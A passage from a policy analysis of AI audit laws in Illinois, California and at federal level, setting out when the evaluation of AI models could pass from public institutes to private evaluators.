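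### Testing the Illinois and California dates

Illinois enacted its audit law in July 2026, so auditors have about a year and a half before 2028 begins. The EU needed longer than that just to approve its first notified body under the medical device rules. Illinois can't have that delay because it doesn't require anyone to approve the auditors. The law also covers very few companies. Five large frontier developers would need five audits a year, compared with the thousands of certificates that European manufacturers needed.

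Illinois is therefore unlikely to run short of firms offering audits. Its bigger problem is that auditors have no accepted standard for judging whether a company has dealt properly with catastrophic risk. The EU has a similar problem with high-risk AI. The first audits could still be useful if auditors thoroughly checked whether each developer had followed its own safety policy and reported which risks the auditors themselves couldn't measure.

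California, by contrast, will approve verifiers but doesn't require developers to hire them, so a shortage of verifiers there can't keep a model off the market. The state has until the start of 2028 to write the rules for approval, so Illinois's first audits could take place before California has approved anyone. California could make its work useful sooner by publishing draft criteria in 2027, which Illinois developers could use to choose auditors before California approves them.

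California will require compliance auditors to register starting in 2029. This shouldn't cause a long queue, because the state doesn't test applicants' competence before registering them. If lawmakers later added a demanding exam, the state would need to approve enough auditors before making the exam compulsory.

Federally required audits every six months would leave less room for delay. Congress could first require developers to keep records and give evaluators access, then require a verdict on each risk only once evaluators had a tested method for assessing it. Evaluators could use that access to develop the missing methods.

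### Signs that a task is ready to change hands

The length of time a public institute has done a task is a poor guide to whether private evaluators can take it over. Better signs would be:

- Separate teams that test the same model reach the same result.
- The score predicts something outside the test, such as how much the model helps real people.
- The written procedure has lasted through several new models without a major rewrite.
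- At least three qualified teams without conflicts of interest can cover the busiest month.
- The work doesn't require classified information.
- The public institute can still repeat some of the tests, and has the legal power to take the task back.

An institute could check evaluators' skill by giving each team ten models, each with a different planted ability, and requiring the team to find at least eight of the abilities. A team that finds nine in ten on average would pass about 93% of the time, while one that finds only half would pass about 5% of the time. The models would be expensive to train, but every evaluator could take the same test if the institute kept the answers secret. The institute would need to replace the models as developers' methods changed.

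Applied to today's tasks, the signs point to different dates for different kinds of work.

| Task | Do separate teams agree? | Can private evaluators get what they need? | Who should do it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a fixed benchmark | Usually, if they use the same model and settings | Yes | Private evaluators |
| Checking whether a developer followed its safety policy | Mostly, because records can settle disputes | Yes, if the developer must open its records | Private auditors, with public inspection |
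| Studying whether a model helps novices with unclassified biology | Less reliably, because participants differ | Mostly | Private teams, with a public body judging the result |
| Searching for hidden abilities | Not yet | Rarely | Mixed teams under public control |
| Testing with classified weapons data | Outsiders can't check | No | Government |

Even a task that shows every sign of being ready for private evaluators can be handed over gradually. In 2019 the FAA took over issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX from Boeing. In September 2025, it let Boeing issue some of them again, with the company and the regulator taking alternate weeks. An AI institute could similarly alternate with a private evaluator, each testing every other release with the same procedure. If the institute kept finding kinds of faults that the evaluator never reported, it could take the work back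 while its own staff still knew how to do it.
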